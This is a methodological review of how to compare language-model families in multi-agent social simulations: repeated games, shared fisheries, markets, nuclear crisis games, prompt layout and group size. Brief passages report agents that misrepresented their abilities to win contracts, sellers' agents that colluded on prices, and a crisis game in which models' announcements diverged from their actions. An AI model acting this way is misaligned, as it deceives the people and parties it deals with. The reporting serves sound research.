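Akkil and colleagues describe their four models as "cost-tier-matched snapshots", all "Fast", "Flash" or "mini" variants. That description fits Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, but not Claude Sonnet 4.6, which belongs to Anthropic's middle line rather than its cheap one, Haiku. On one short test at NC-Bench, a website that records models' scores and costs, Sonnet 4.6 cost $0.0035, nearly nine times as much as Grok 4.1 Fast at $0.0004. Affonso, who had no stake in the matter, put Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini in a budget group and Sonnet 4.6 in an expensive group, whose models cost 10 to 30 times more per trial.

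So the claim of matched tiers doesn't hold for Claude, the model that came out best. We don't know whether the mismatch helped Claude, because no one has published results for a town of Haiku agents. The choice of model would have mattered in Affonso's games, where Gemini 3 Flash cooperated less than Sonnet 4.6 but more than Haiku 4.5. The comparison with Sonnet is rough because the opponents changed, but Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash faced nearly the same opponents.

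Matching models on capability is harder than matching them on price, because models that score the same on one test may score very differently on another. It is easier to require that every model understand the rules. Saponara and colleagues gave their models the comprehension test from the original human experiment. Most passed more than 97 per cent of the time, but GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and the smaller Qwen model passed less than 23 per cent of the time. A model that often fails this test and takes the pot early may have misunderstood the game rather than acted selfishly. Investigators can report such models separately so that readers don't mistake a difference in comprehension for one in character.

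Many models can also write out *reasoning* before they answer, and an operator can often turn this on or off. It made little difference to two models in Affonso's games: Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 per cent of the time without reasoning and 39.3 per cent with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 28.5 to 26.5 per cent. But when Bin Tareaf added an instruction to reason step by step, Qwen3-8B's cooperation rate fell by 99 percentage points. Nobody can tell in advance which models will react, so a comparison should use the same setting throughout or test each model both ways. Some models don't allow reasoning to be switched off, so a perfect match isn't always possible.

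A claim about families needs more than one of these pairings. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) comes close to a suitable plan, with three models from each of four families: a large advanced model, a smaller advanced one and a large one from an older generation. Because every family has the same three roles, the analysis can estimate the effects of size and generation while holding family constant. The paper found differences between families in answers to questions from cognitive psychology. However, any plan with a single model per role has to assume that a new generation changes every family in roughly the same way. The GPT Minis and the Gemini Flash models moved in opposite directions, which shows that this assumption can be false.

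### The case for real family traits

Models in the same family are likely to resemble each other somewhat, because a developer can reuse data and training methods from one model to the next and can train all its models towards the same written guidelines. Anthropic's *constitutional AI*, for example, uses a written list of principles to guide training.

The evidence that models in a family resemble each other is most consistent for what they write about and how they phrase it. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (Qiao, Ding and Fan, 2026) gave 32 models from six families the same 10,000 prompts and found that the answers clustered by family. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) compared 16 models given almost no instructions. Except for DeepSeek, models of one family produced very similar material whatever their size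 or reasoning style. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) cites a study by Jukiewicz in which 18 models graded more than 6,000 programming assignments. Models from one provider graded alike, although the full-size models did better than the mini and nano versions.

Models in the same family can explain their choices in similar terms and still behave differently. Affonso found that Claude models of all sizes explain their moves in much the same language, with frequent references to fairness. But after a partner had cooperated, Opus 4.6 cooperated in return 93 per cent of the time and Haiku 4.5 only 69 per cent.

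*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) helps separate the effects of a model's generation and its developer. It put 38 models through the same short conversations, in which a user insists that 5 × 9 is 54, for instance, or begs for a backdated doctor's note. Whether a model gave in depended mainly on its generation. The oldest third gave in 43 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for models released since mid-2025. How a model held out or gave in depended on its developer. Anthropic's models named the user's feelings, warned of consequences and offered alternatives more often than the rest, while OpenAI's warned less often and rarely mentioned their own rules. Google's models cited their own nature or rules at three times the usual rate, but automated and human readers agreed only moderately on when a model was doing this.

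Parikh also measured the effect of a user adding "right?" to a statement. This raised agreement by four and seven points in the oldest GPT and Claude models, respectively, and lowered it by 28 and 32 points in the newest. On this measure, the newest models in the two families are thus closer to each other than to the oldest models in their own family, and the same is true of the oldest. Parikh cautions that release date is correlated with size, price tier and training method, so even this pattern doesn't isolate the effect of a generation.

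The best evidence for a behavioural family trait comes from the larger models in Affonso's table. Four Claude models, from two lines and two generations, all cooperated more than the five GPT and Gemini models against the same set of fixed opponents. If the developer made no difference, the four Claude models would take the top four of nine places only once in 126 times. The result is real but limited, because closely related models are not independent draws and each model met each opponent only once per game. The resemblance also weakens in the final round, when a partner can no longer retaliate. Three of the Claude models still cooperated 56 to 59 per cent of the time, but Sonnet 4.5 dropped to 32 per cent.

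Family resemblance may vary by developer. Affonso scored how close each model's explanations were to those of its own family, on a scale from −1 to 1 where a negative score means that another developer's models are closer. Claude models averaged 0.48 and GPT models −0.60. Without the Claude models, explanations from the same developer were no more alike than explanations from different developers. On this measure, knowing that an untested model is a Claude model helps predict its behaviour, while knowing that it is a GPT model helps very little. Differences between families may also fade, since Qiao and colleagues found that the distances between them have been shrinking.

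## Choosing the setting: repeated games, shared resources, crises and open worlds

The large Claude models that behaved alike in Affonso's tests were playing short games with a fixed table of payoffs. Testing whether they would also share a water supply or back down in a crisis requires a different setting, and every setting has drawbacks. A short game takes seconds, so an investigator can collect thousands of decisions and can often calculate the best move. In an open world such as Emergence World, agents can do things nobody planned for, such as preparing a welcome for a resident who never arrives. But one run lasts 15 days, and its outcome can have many causes. Fisheries, markets and crisis games fall between these two kinds of setting.

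### Reading a strategy from moves

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting scores higher whatever the partner does. It earns 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Repeating the game changes this because the partner can retaliate in later rounds.

Suppose the partner follows Grim Trigger, a fixed strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for good. After each round, the game ends with probability *p*. A player who always cooperates gets 3 points a round, for an expected total of 3/*p*. A player who always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + (1 − *p*)/*p*. With a 10 per cent chance of ending, cooperation earns 30 points and defection 14. With a 75 per cent chance, cooperation earns 4 and defection 5.3. The investigator therefore knows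 in advance what a player who wants points should do against this partner, a benchmark that no simulated town offers.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, used both of these probabilities, and 25 per cent, in seven tournaments. Most tournaments had 24 players, made up of two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. Every player played every other, which took 276 matches. Strategies that scored well then gained copies at the expense of the rest, and the new population played again, for a total of five phases. The models, prompted to maximise their total score, made nearly 32,000 decisions.

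A count of cooperative moves is weak evidence of a player's strategy, because a player surrounded by defectors will defect a lot too. Payne and Alloui-Cros therefore sorted each decision by the outcome of the previous round. The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves after each outcome, from a tournament in which three language models played one another, a statistical program and a random player. The last row shows what Tit for Tat, which copies its partner's last move, would do by definition.

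| Player | After both cooperated | After being betrayed | After betraying the partner | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98.7 | 62.6 | 64.7 | 39.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 99.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.2 | 9.1 | 15.9 | 15.1 |
| Tit for Tat | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The three models behaved almost identically as long as nobody defected, and their overall cooperation rates were all between 92 and 96 per cent. After a betrayal, Claude cooperated again nearly two thirds of the time, while Gemini hardly ever did.

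In the tournament with a 75 per cent chance of ending, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2 per cent of its moves and GPT-4o Mini in 96 per cent. Gemini finished with 16 of the 24 places, and GPT-4o Mini had died out by the third phase, but these population figures exaggerate the difference because the rule for handing out places squares each strategy's relative score. Inattention would explain GPT-4o Mini's cooperation as well as kindness does. The model had instructions to maximise its score, and cooperating was the worse move. In a small sample of its explanations from that tournament, only three of ten mentioned that the game would probably end soon, whereas nearly all of Gemini's did.

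Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, with small models that are now out of date. The OpenAI model cooperated more than the Google model in all seven tournaments, across two model generations, though in three of them by only about three points. The underlying figures varied considerably. GPT-4o Mini cooperated after 15.5 per cent of betrayals in the tournament against mostly classic strategies, compared with 47.3 per cent in another tournament with the same 10 per cent chance of ending. Sorting the moves removes only some of the opponents' influence, since a first betrayal by a reliable partner means something different from the tenth by a habitual cheat. It also leaves less data behind each figure, and GPT-4o Mini's forgiveness rate in the 75 per cent tournament is based on six occasions.

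A fixed game also lets an investigator change one part and observe the effect. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play one another for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds they could see. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, cooperated 92 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it could see two rounds, and 21 per cent when it could see 80. To test whether the amount of text or its content was responsible, Liu and colleagues kept the length the same but replaced the real record with an invented one in which everyone had cooperated. Across their tests, this restored much of the cooperation, which suggests that the content was responsible. It would be very hard to make that substitution without altering anything else in a simulated town, where memories, needs and news all change together.

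The larger GPT-OSS-120B kept cooperating as the record grew. The two models would look nearly alike in a test with a short memory, but more than 70 points apart in a test with a long one.

### Games over generations, and markets

In the donor game, reputation matters more than retaliation. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) ran the game with three models in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. In each round, a donor decides how much to give a partner it has never met, who receives double the amount. The donor can see what the partner gave in the previous round, and what the partner's own partner had given before that, up to three steps back. After 12 rounds, the richer half of the 12 agents survive, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each model had five runs of ten generations, and all agents in a run used the same model.

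Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents built up cooperation in three of five runs. GPT-4o groups became slightly poorer over the generations in all five, and several Gemini 1.5 Flash groups improved and then declined sharply. The three successful Claude runs started with average donations of 50, 53 and 54 per cent, and the two that failed started with 44 and 47 per cent. A difference of a few percentage points at the start may have determined whether cooperation grew, though five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

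Measuring success by average final wealth magnifies differences in generosity. Agents start with 10 units and finish with an average of about 390 if everyone always gives away half, or 30,720 if everyone always gives away everything. Doubling generosity therefore multiplies the result by almost 80. The ranking of the three models is still fairly reliable within this game, because the pattern held when Vallinder and Hughes changed the multiplier from 2 to 1.5 or 3. The models also differed in a version where donors could pay to destroy a partner's wealth. Gemini agents punished partners in 14 per cent of encounters and impoverished themselves, while Claude agents punished partners in fewer than one in a thousand.

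However, cooperation could rise even if generous agents had no advantage. Each new agent rewrites the strategies it has read, so a model that tends to make them slightly more generous each time would produce the same trend. Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility and do not rule it out.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, show how to check whether a setting's incentives caused a change in behaviour. They had 20 agents, all on Claude Sonnet 4.6, solve arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one took its place with a reworded copy of a profitable agent's instructions. One market fined agents for wrong answers, and another charged them for every token they wrote. In a neutral version, the software removed agents at random. They ran each version ten times. Accuracy began at 37 or 38 per cent in all three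 and ended at 94 per cent under fines, 10 per cent under token charges and 67 per cent in the neutral version. The neutral rise might be chance, but if it is real, rewording alone accounts for about half of the improvement that one would otherwise credit to the fines.

Agents on the same model ended up 84 points apart in accuracy in the two markets, though nobody had told them what their market paid for. The carelessness in the token market came from how that market selected the agents' instructions, but a reader who saw only that market might conclude that Claude agents are careless. The experiment used only one model, so it can't compare families. The other market results that Pilgrim and colleagues describe don't show which developer's agents trade more honestly either. In one, by Ying and colleagues, agents that rewrote their own instructions began to misrepresent their abilities and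 won more contracts. In another, by Tian, two sellers' agents came to collude on prices with the help of a shared adviser. These experiments show what competition can bring out in agents, but comparing families would require putting several models from each developer through the same market, with a neutral version for each.

### Shared resources, then and now

The 2024 GovSim results are now dated, and even then GPT-4o led Claude 3 Opus only narrowly. Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five times in each of three games. GPT-4o survived eight runs and Claude 3 Opus survived seven. Eight of the 13 models in the main results never survived.

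Researchers have since built survival games with newer models, for example in *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), but the closest successor to GovSim is *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026). Rehm keeps the lake and the five agents and adds hunger. Each agent needs seven tons a month, and one that can't cover this from its catch and savings drops out for good. A run succeeds if the lake lasts twelve months and nobody starves. Together the agents need 35 tons a month. In the ordinary lake 50 are available, but in the harshest version the lake shrinks until it yields only 28. Some groups could also write laws, as short computer programs, and vote on them. The table gives the percentage of successful runs, with five runs in each cell.

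| Model | Enough fish | Enough fish, with laws | Too few fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With five runs, one lucky month can move a score by 20 points, so the scores of 60 and 80 are effectively tied. The 0s and 100s in the first column are far enough apart to be meaningful. But the scores in that column don't group by developer, since the two Claude models are 60 points apart and so are the two Mistral models.

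The two zeros in that column also have opposite causes. Haiku 4.5 groups overfished every month and emptied the lake in under three months on average. Mistral Large 3 groups never overfished, and their lake lasted the full year every time, but they caught so little that most of the agents starved. The success rate alone doesn't distinguish between these two failures.

GPT-5.4 Mini's perfect score made it look like the most reliable model in the full lake, but the score may have come from a fixed rule that happened to suit that lake. Its groups caught 70 per cent of what the lake could have yielded over the year, with no variation between runs and no inequality between agents. This would result if every agent took just the seven tons it needed each month. That rule works well in a full lake, but in the shrinking lake it takes 35 tons when only 28 will grow back, and those runs all ended after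 exactly seven months.

### Crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026), who had earlier co-authored the tournament study, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then privately chose an action from a ladder of 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The gap between announcement and action gives a measure of deception, which an ordinary prisoner's dilemma doesn't have.

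Claude won 67 per cent of its games against the other models, GPT-5.2 won 50 per cent and Gemini won 33 per cent, but Claude did better than GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline. In those games, Claude won all six it played and GPT-5.2 lost all four. In games with a deadline, Claude won two of six and GPT-5.2 won six of eight. Payne scored each rung of the ladder, with the first use of nuclear weapons at 450 and all-out war at 1,000. GPT-5.2's typical peak score rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one.

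Claude's win rate fell sharply under deadlines, but its behaviour barely changed. Its escalation typically peaked at about 850, a threat of strategic attack, with or without a deadline. In the deadline games, it still beat Gemini two games to one but lost all three to GPT-5.2, the opponent whose behaviour had changed. A win rate depends on the opponent as well as the model, so treating Claude's as a trait would suggest a weakness under time pressure that the escalation figures don't show.

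The worst outcomes need similar care, because they don't always reflect how restrained a model was. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war in two games and Claude in none, but in both games GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, which the software's accident simulation escalated to all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

Payne interprets the reversal as a response to deadlines, but acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios. A scenario about a collapsing regime differs from one about a rising rival in more than its time limit. Playing each scenario both with and without a deadline would separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story. The shift in GPT-5.2's behaviour is large enough to be a good reason to test models under both conditions, but the percentages are based on as few as four games.

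None of the three models ever chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when losing, a similarity that a ranking would not show. Either the models share a reluctance to give way, or the game makes giving way look pointless, and we can't tell which from a contest among these three.

### Halfway to an open world

The Energy Society gives agents more freedom in small steps. Five small open-weight models, with one agent each, share a simulation for 30 simulated days. Every day an agent can answer an exam question for energy, donate energy or do nothing. Writing text uses energy, and an agent that runs out stays switched off until another agent donates some to it. Hansen and colleagues ran each version five times. When they changed the stated goal from maximising one's own energy to maximising the group's, agents began to revive others, sometimes sacrificing their own survival.

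Even here, a model's survival depends on a mix of how much it writes, how well it does in exams and how much energy it is charged per token. A model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) is charged one and a half times as much per token as one with 4 billion. Hansen and colleagues therefore ran a version with the same rate for every model. The larger models still used the most energy, so the higher rate alone did not explain their trouble. The researchers also checked the effects of memory and discussion by removing each in turn.

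Every feature an investigator adds to a world needs this kind of check. The published worlds in Emergence World differed only in their models, so they can't show which of the town's many features the Grok deaths depended on.

Rehm regained some control while keeping the element of surprise. In one run, agents on Mistral Small 4 had passed a conservation law with a clause that could later expel a member. Rehm froze the run at that point, edited two entries in the law, and put the variants to eight models in 2,400 separate votes. The law won 8 per cent of votes when the ballot named an agent to be expelled at once, and 55 per cent when the expulsion lay in the future and the ballot named nobody. Two thirds of the explanations for votes on the delayed version mentioned the clause, so most voters had noticed it, but the models responded to it very differently. Every Haiku 4.5 voter that mentioned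 the expulsion still voted for the law, while GPT-5.4 Nano mentioned it in 95 per cent of its explanations and never voted for the law.

An investigator could do the same for a town by taking the moment before Blackbox first punched Anchor in the Grok world and giving each model the same memories, needs and tools a thousand times. This would show how often each model throws the punch, but not what follows. It could also test a model on a quarrel that it would never have let get that far. These limits are acceptable for a claim about how models react to provocation.

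### When a difference has room to show

Simulations sometimes find almost no difference between models, possibly because of the task. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SOCIOVERSE2*, write any social simulation as *B* = *f*(*P*, *E*), where behaviour *B* depends on a population *P*, an environment *E* and an engine *f* that turns the two into actions. Comparing models means changing *f* while holding *P* and *E* fixed. If the population and environment leave only one sensible action, all competent models will take it, and if they make success impossible, all models will fail.

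Rehm's shrinking lake, where every group without laws failed, is an example of the second problem. Measuring how long each group lasted before failing can still reveal differences between models. Those failed runs lasted five months on average for Haiku 4.5 and nearly twelve for Qwen 3.5 Flash.

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, illustrates the first problem and a way to address it. Four agents draw on a common fund that doubles after each round up to a limit. When all four had equal power, five of the six models in the main results kept the fund going in all five runs. Borah then made one agent a king, who moves last and may take everything that is left. GPT-4o still kept the fund going in every run, o3 did so in two, and the other four models never did. Adding a king put GPT-4o and GPT-5 at opposite extremes, although their survival rates were identical when power was equal.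 Since five of the six models are OpenAI's, these differences are another reason not to treat one model as representative of its family.

Two-player games can produce the same ceiling effect. Liu and colleagues tested seven models in four games, and 10 of the 28 model-game combinations stayed at 95 per cent cooperation or more at every memory length. A study that used only those combinations would correctly find that the models behave alike in those games, but the finding might not hold in others.

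Finding little difference between models can still be useful. If a company's task resembles Borah's game among equals, the company learns that most of these models are adequate and that it can choose on price. It would be a mistake to apply the result to a setting where one agent has more power than the others.

### Matching the setting to the claim

Suppose the investigator with the Alder and Birch models wants to claim that Alder agents are better at sharing a resource. These steps would lead to a suitable setting.

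1. Write down the behaviour and the circumstances in which it should appear. "Alder agents keep to a fair share when the others can see their catch" is specific enough to test. "Alder is cooperative" isn't.
2. Use the simplest setting that contains those circumstances. A claim about forgiveness needs only two players and a repeated game. A claim about sharing needs a resource that can run out, and a claim about self-government needs agents that can make rules.
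3. Work out what good play looks like. In the fishery it is ten tons each. Without such a benchmark, it's hard to tell greed from bad arithmetic, or restraint from timidity.
4. Try the setting on a few models and adjust its difficulty until some runs succeed and some fail. These should not be the models in the comparison, because an investigator who tunes the lake on Alder and Birch can keep going until the preferred one wins.
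5. Repeat the test in a setting with the same dilemma but different details, such as a pasture or a shared budget.
6. If the claim is about real use, add an open world to look for behaviour that nobody thought to test. When something striking happens, freeze the moment and replay it with every model.

Results from different settings may well disagree. Suppose Alder outlasts Birch in the fishery, but the two cooperate equally often in the prisoner's dilemma. Perhaps nearly every model cooperates in that version of the dilemma, which the investigator can check by raising the reward for defecting. Birch may also have misjudged how fast fish grow back. A few questions about the rules, like those Saponara and colleagues asked before their games, should expose that error. The difference could also depend on a feature unique to the fishery, such as the monthly discussion, which the investigator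 can test by removing it. If there were only a few runs, the difference may also be due to chance.

If the difference survives these checks, the claim should state the condition under which it holds, for example that Birch agents overfish when the group talks or when the lake is shrinking. This is narrower than a claim about a general trait but more useful to a buyer, who can check whether the condition applies. A difference that appears in several dissimilar settings is more likely to be a trait of the model.

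Claude was the most forgiving of the three language models in the 2025 tournaments, but in the 2026 crises it was what Payne calls "a calculating hawk" and used nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games. Payne nevertheless sees striking parallels between the models' personalities in the two studies, and describes the earlier Claude as a flexible and sophisticated strategist. A description that fits both results doesn't predict much about how Claude would behave in a third setting. The two studies also used different models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, so the change may come from the model, the setting or both. Running Sonnet 4 in the 2025 tournaments would be an easy first step towards separating these explanations.

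## Holding everything but the model equal

Running Claude Sonnet 4 in the 2025 tournaments would show the effect of changing the model if nothing else changed. A fair comparison needs to give every model the same prompt, tools and rules, but this isn't enough, because two models can treat the same text differently. Suppose a prompt lists a fisher's aims as bullet points. If Birch treats the list as orders and Alder treats it as background, Birch will look greedier on this prompt, though it might not on another.

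Each result is then the sum of five parts:

result = overall average + model effect + prompt effect + model-by-prompt effect + luck of the run

When two models share a prompt, subtracting one result from the other removes the overall average and the prompt effect but leaves the model-by-prompt effect, which is how far a model's behaviour on that prompt departs from its usual behaviour. A study with one prompt can't separate this effect from the model effect, just as a study with one model per family can't separate the model from the family.

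### One persona in three layouts

Ye and colleagues tested for this problem in the experiment where a bulleted persona changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. They gave every agent the same aims, which were to maximise its long-term payoff, look for exploitable patterns in the opponent's play, and stay competitive, but wrote them as prose, a bulleted list or a two-column table. Two copies of one model then played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs per layout. Changing the layout shifted Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation by about 77 percentage points, about as much as GPT-5.2's. The shift was about 36 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about one point for DeepSeek-V3.2.

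*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, a fuller study by the same team (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), gives the changes for each layout separately. The table shows them in percentage points relative to the prose version.

| Model | Prose to bullets | Prose to table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

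DeepSeek was therefore a little less steady than the earlier figure of one point suggests.

The three versions don't match perfectly. Staying competitive comes at the end of a sentence in the prose but has its own line in the bullets and the table. That might explain why Gemini cooperated less with those two. It can't explain GPT-5.2's behaviour, because GPT-5.2 cooperated almost as often with the table as with the prose.

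When comparing models, whether the layout changes their ranking matters more than how far it shifts any one model's rate. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2 per cent of rounds with prose, 97.0 per cent with the table and 23.0 per cent with bullets. DeepSeek's rate fell by 7.7 points from prose to table, and since it cannot have started above 100 per cent, it was at most 92.3 per cent with the table, below GPT-5.2's. DeepSeek's rate barely changed between prose and bullets, so it must have been higher than GPT-5.2's with bullets, unless DeepSeek was already cooperating in less than a quarter of rounds with prose. Outside that case, which model a study found more cooperative would depend on whether the researcher happened to write the persona as a table or as bullets.

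The ranking of Claude and Gemini probably reversed too. Claude's cooperation rate was 63 points lower with bullets than with the table, while Gemini's was almost the same in both formats. With the table, Claude's rate was higher than Gemini's or within a point of it. With bullets, Claude cooperated in at most 22 per cent of rounds, so Gemini ranked higher if its rate was above 22 per cent.

GPT-5.2 and Claude, the two most sensitive models, kept their order. GPT-5.2 led by at least 11 points with the table and was still slightly ahead with bullets, because both models had fallen by similar amounts. A large prompt effect doesn't change a ranking if the models share it. Nor does a small effect prove that a model behaves consistently across prompts, since one that already defects nearly all the time can't cooperate much less.

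The effect of the layout also depended on the opponent. Against a program that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the prose. Cooperating with such a program earns three points and defecting earns five, so two points is the largest gap possible, and GPT-5.2 must have cooperated in practically every round with the prose and defected in practically every round with the table. Yet when it played a copy of itself, it cooperated at least 97 per cent of the time with either layout. This may be because the prompt described the program as following a fixed policy, but described the copy as another model with the same prompt, which gives an agent some reason to expect that its partner will choose as it does.

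### The description of the game and the record of play

Ye and colleagues also kept the persona in prose and changed how the prompt described the game. A moralised version presented the two moves as cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person. This raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points and DeepSeek's by 2.2. The changes in Claude and Gemini were too small to distinguish from chance. Another version called cooperation the safer move and defection the riskier one, even though only a player who cooperates can end a round with nothing. Under this description, DeepSeek's cooperation fell by 6.7 points and Claude's rose by 3.3.

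The researchers don't discuss another difference in these figures. If moral language raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points, the rate under the standard description can't have been above 80.7 per cent. But GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2 per cent of rounds in the layout test, which used the same prose persona and the same neutral names for the moves. The likely cause is the wording of the game descriptions. The agent was told to maximise its total points in one test and to choose "a reasonable action" in the other. If so, cooperation differed by at least 17 points between two neutral descriptions of the same game, which is almost as much as the effect of the moral language.

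The format of the game's record mattered less. The researchers showed agents the earlier rounds as a table or as sentences, with or without running totals. Apart from Gemini, the largest change was 6.2 points, in GPT-5.2. Gemini changed by up to 13.8 points, but its results varied so much between runs that this could be chance. The length of the record did matter in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

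The effect of prompt layout on a model may depend on the setting. Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network on which 100 agents argued about regulating AI. They wrote the personas either as bullets or as prose and recorded how often agents replied to or reposted someone with a different view. GPT-5.2 agents did this about five percentage points more often with prose than with bullets, and Gemini agents two points more. Claude agents did it one point less often and DeepSeek agents seven points less. Layout had affected DeepSeek least in the two-player game but affected it most here, although the network ran on a newer version, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Because some models' scores rose and others fell, an investigator couldn't correct for layout by adding the same amount to each score.

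Tuning the prompt separately for each model makes sense in a mathematics test, because everyone agrees that a higher score is better. Social behaviour has no such agreed target, so if an investigator adjusts Birch's prompt until Birch cooperates, the result reflects the investigator's persistence as much as the model's behaviour. It is safer to write several versions of the prompt with the same meaning before the test, run every model on all of them, and report each model's range as well as its average. If Alder conserves more fish than Birch in every version, the wording probably isn't responsible for the difference. If the models' ranking changes between versions, the investigator can still make a claim about one prompt, which may be all that a company with a fixed prompt needs.

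### The program around the model

The prompts in Akkil and colleagues' single-model towns differed in one line, which told each agent which model powered its "brain", although they describe the underlying model as the only thing that varied. A model's training data may include a good deal about its own brand, and an agent told that it is Grok might act as people say Grok acts. No one has tested whether this happened. Removing the line from some runs, or giving some agents the wrong model name, would show whether it affects their behaviour.

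The available tools could also differ between towns, because some, including punching, appear only when an agent's recent reasoning makes them relevant. An agent that writes about a grievance may therefore be offered the option to punch when an agent that never mentions one is not. The rule is the same for every model, but it can turn a difference in what models write into a larger difference in what they do. An investigator could measure how much of the gap in violence comes from this rule by offering every agent all the tools in a second set of runs.

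How a study scores invalid replies can also affect a comparison. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments by Ye and colleagues, each agent had to answer in a set format. If the software couldn't find a valid move after one retry, it recorded a defection. A model that often gets the format wrong would then look selfish. Counting unreadable replies separately from defections avoids this.

*Temperature* is a setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. Ye and colleagues used 0.3 for every model, which is fairly low, while Akkil and colleagues left each model on its developer's default. Both choices are defensible, since defaults are closer to what most customers would get and a common value removes a difference in settings. But the same temperature can produce different amounts of variety in two models, so a common value doesn't guarantee an equal comparison. Running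 a few extra games at a second temperature is the simplest way to check whether the ranking depends on this setting.

Reasoning needs similar care, because an instruction to reason step by step nearly eliminated cooperation in one of the Qwen models that Bin Tareaf tested. The agents in the Grok town ran on a version of Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched off, but Akkil and colleagues list no reasoning setting for the other three models. If any of those reasoned before acting, the towns differed in how much their agents reasoned as well as in which developer's model they used. Investigators should record how much reasoning each model writes before each move, because two models on the same nominal setting may write very different amounts.

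Memory length is another setting that can favour one model. When Ye and colleagues let agents on the simulated social network see four rounds of recent activity instead of two, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek agents interacted more with those who shared their views, but GPT-5.2 agents did not. The measured gap between GPT-5.2 and the other models would therefore depend on memory length, even if all the models in each comparison had the same memory.

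Checks of this kind can disagree. In the May paper, Ye and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 agents formed tighter clusters when they saw ten posts at a time instead of five, and that making agents active more often had no clear effect. In October they found a clear effect of activity but not of the longer feed. They had changed their statistical tests in the meantime, but the estimated effect of the longer feed had also shrunk to almost nothing. A single check of a setting is therefore weak grounds for ignoring it in later studies.

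No one can vary every setting at once, and the claim being tested is the best guide to which ones to fix. If the claim is about Alder agents with a two-round memory, the investigator should keep the memory at two rounds. If it is about Alder agents in general, the investigator should vary the memory length and see whether the difference from Birch persists.

### Groups of different sizes

Many studies use only one group size. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) showed how much can depend on that choice in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They used the *naming game*, in which a program repeatedly picks two agents at random and asks each to choose one of two words. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers only its own recent rounds. According to Quadir's August 2026 summary of the published version for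 City St George's, University of London, the agents never learn that they belong to a group. All agents in a group ran on the same model.

Groups nearly always settled on one word, but not always the word their members preferred at the start. Given a choice between "straight" and "gay", a single Llama 3.1 agent leaned towards "straight". Groups of six or more came to favour "gay", while smaller groups did not. The model, task and prompt were the same throughout.

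Chance explains part of this. In a small group, the first few choices can decide the outcome, and those choices follow each agent's initial leaning. In a large group, chance differences in early choices tend to cancel out, and the outcome depends more on how agents react to the words they have recently seen. These are separate tendencies of the same model, and group size affects which one an experiment measures.

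Using the same group size for every model doesn't make the comparison fair either. Flint and colleagues found that larger groups were more predictable and that, above a certain size, they always chose the same word. That size could be as small as two agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for a Qwen model choosing between "Black" and "White". A group of 24 is therefore well above the threshold in the first case and far below it in the second. Groups of 24 Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her" over "his", while GPT-4o and Llama groups of the same size settled on "his". Single agents of all four models had started with almost identical preferences, so testing them one at a time would have revealed almost no difference.

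The very large groups consisted of simulated agents, not live models. The researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible recent history, and the agents followed those probabilities. They compared the method with direct runs and found close agreement. The models are also old now, and choosing a word is very different from managing a water supply. The experiment shows that group size can reverse a result, but not how often it does so in practice.

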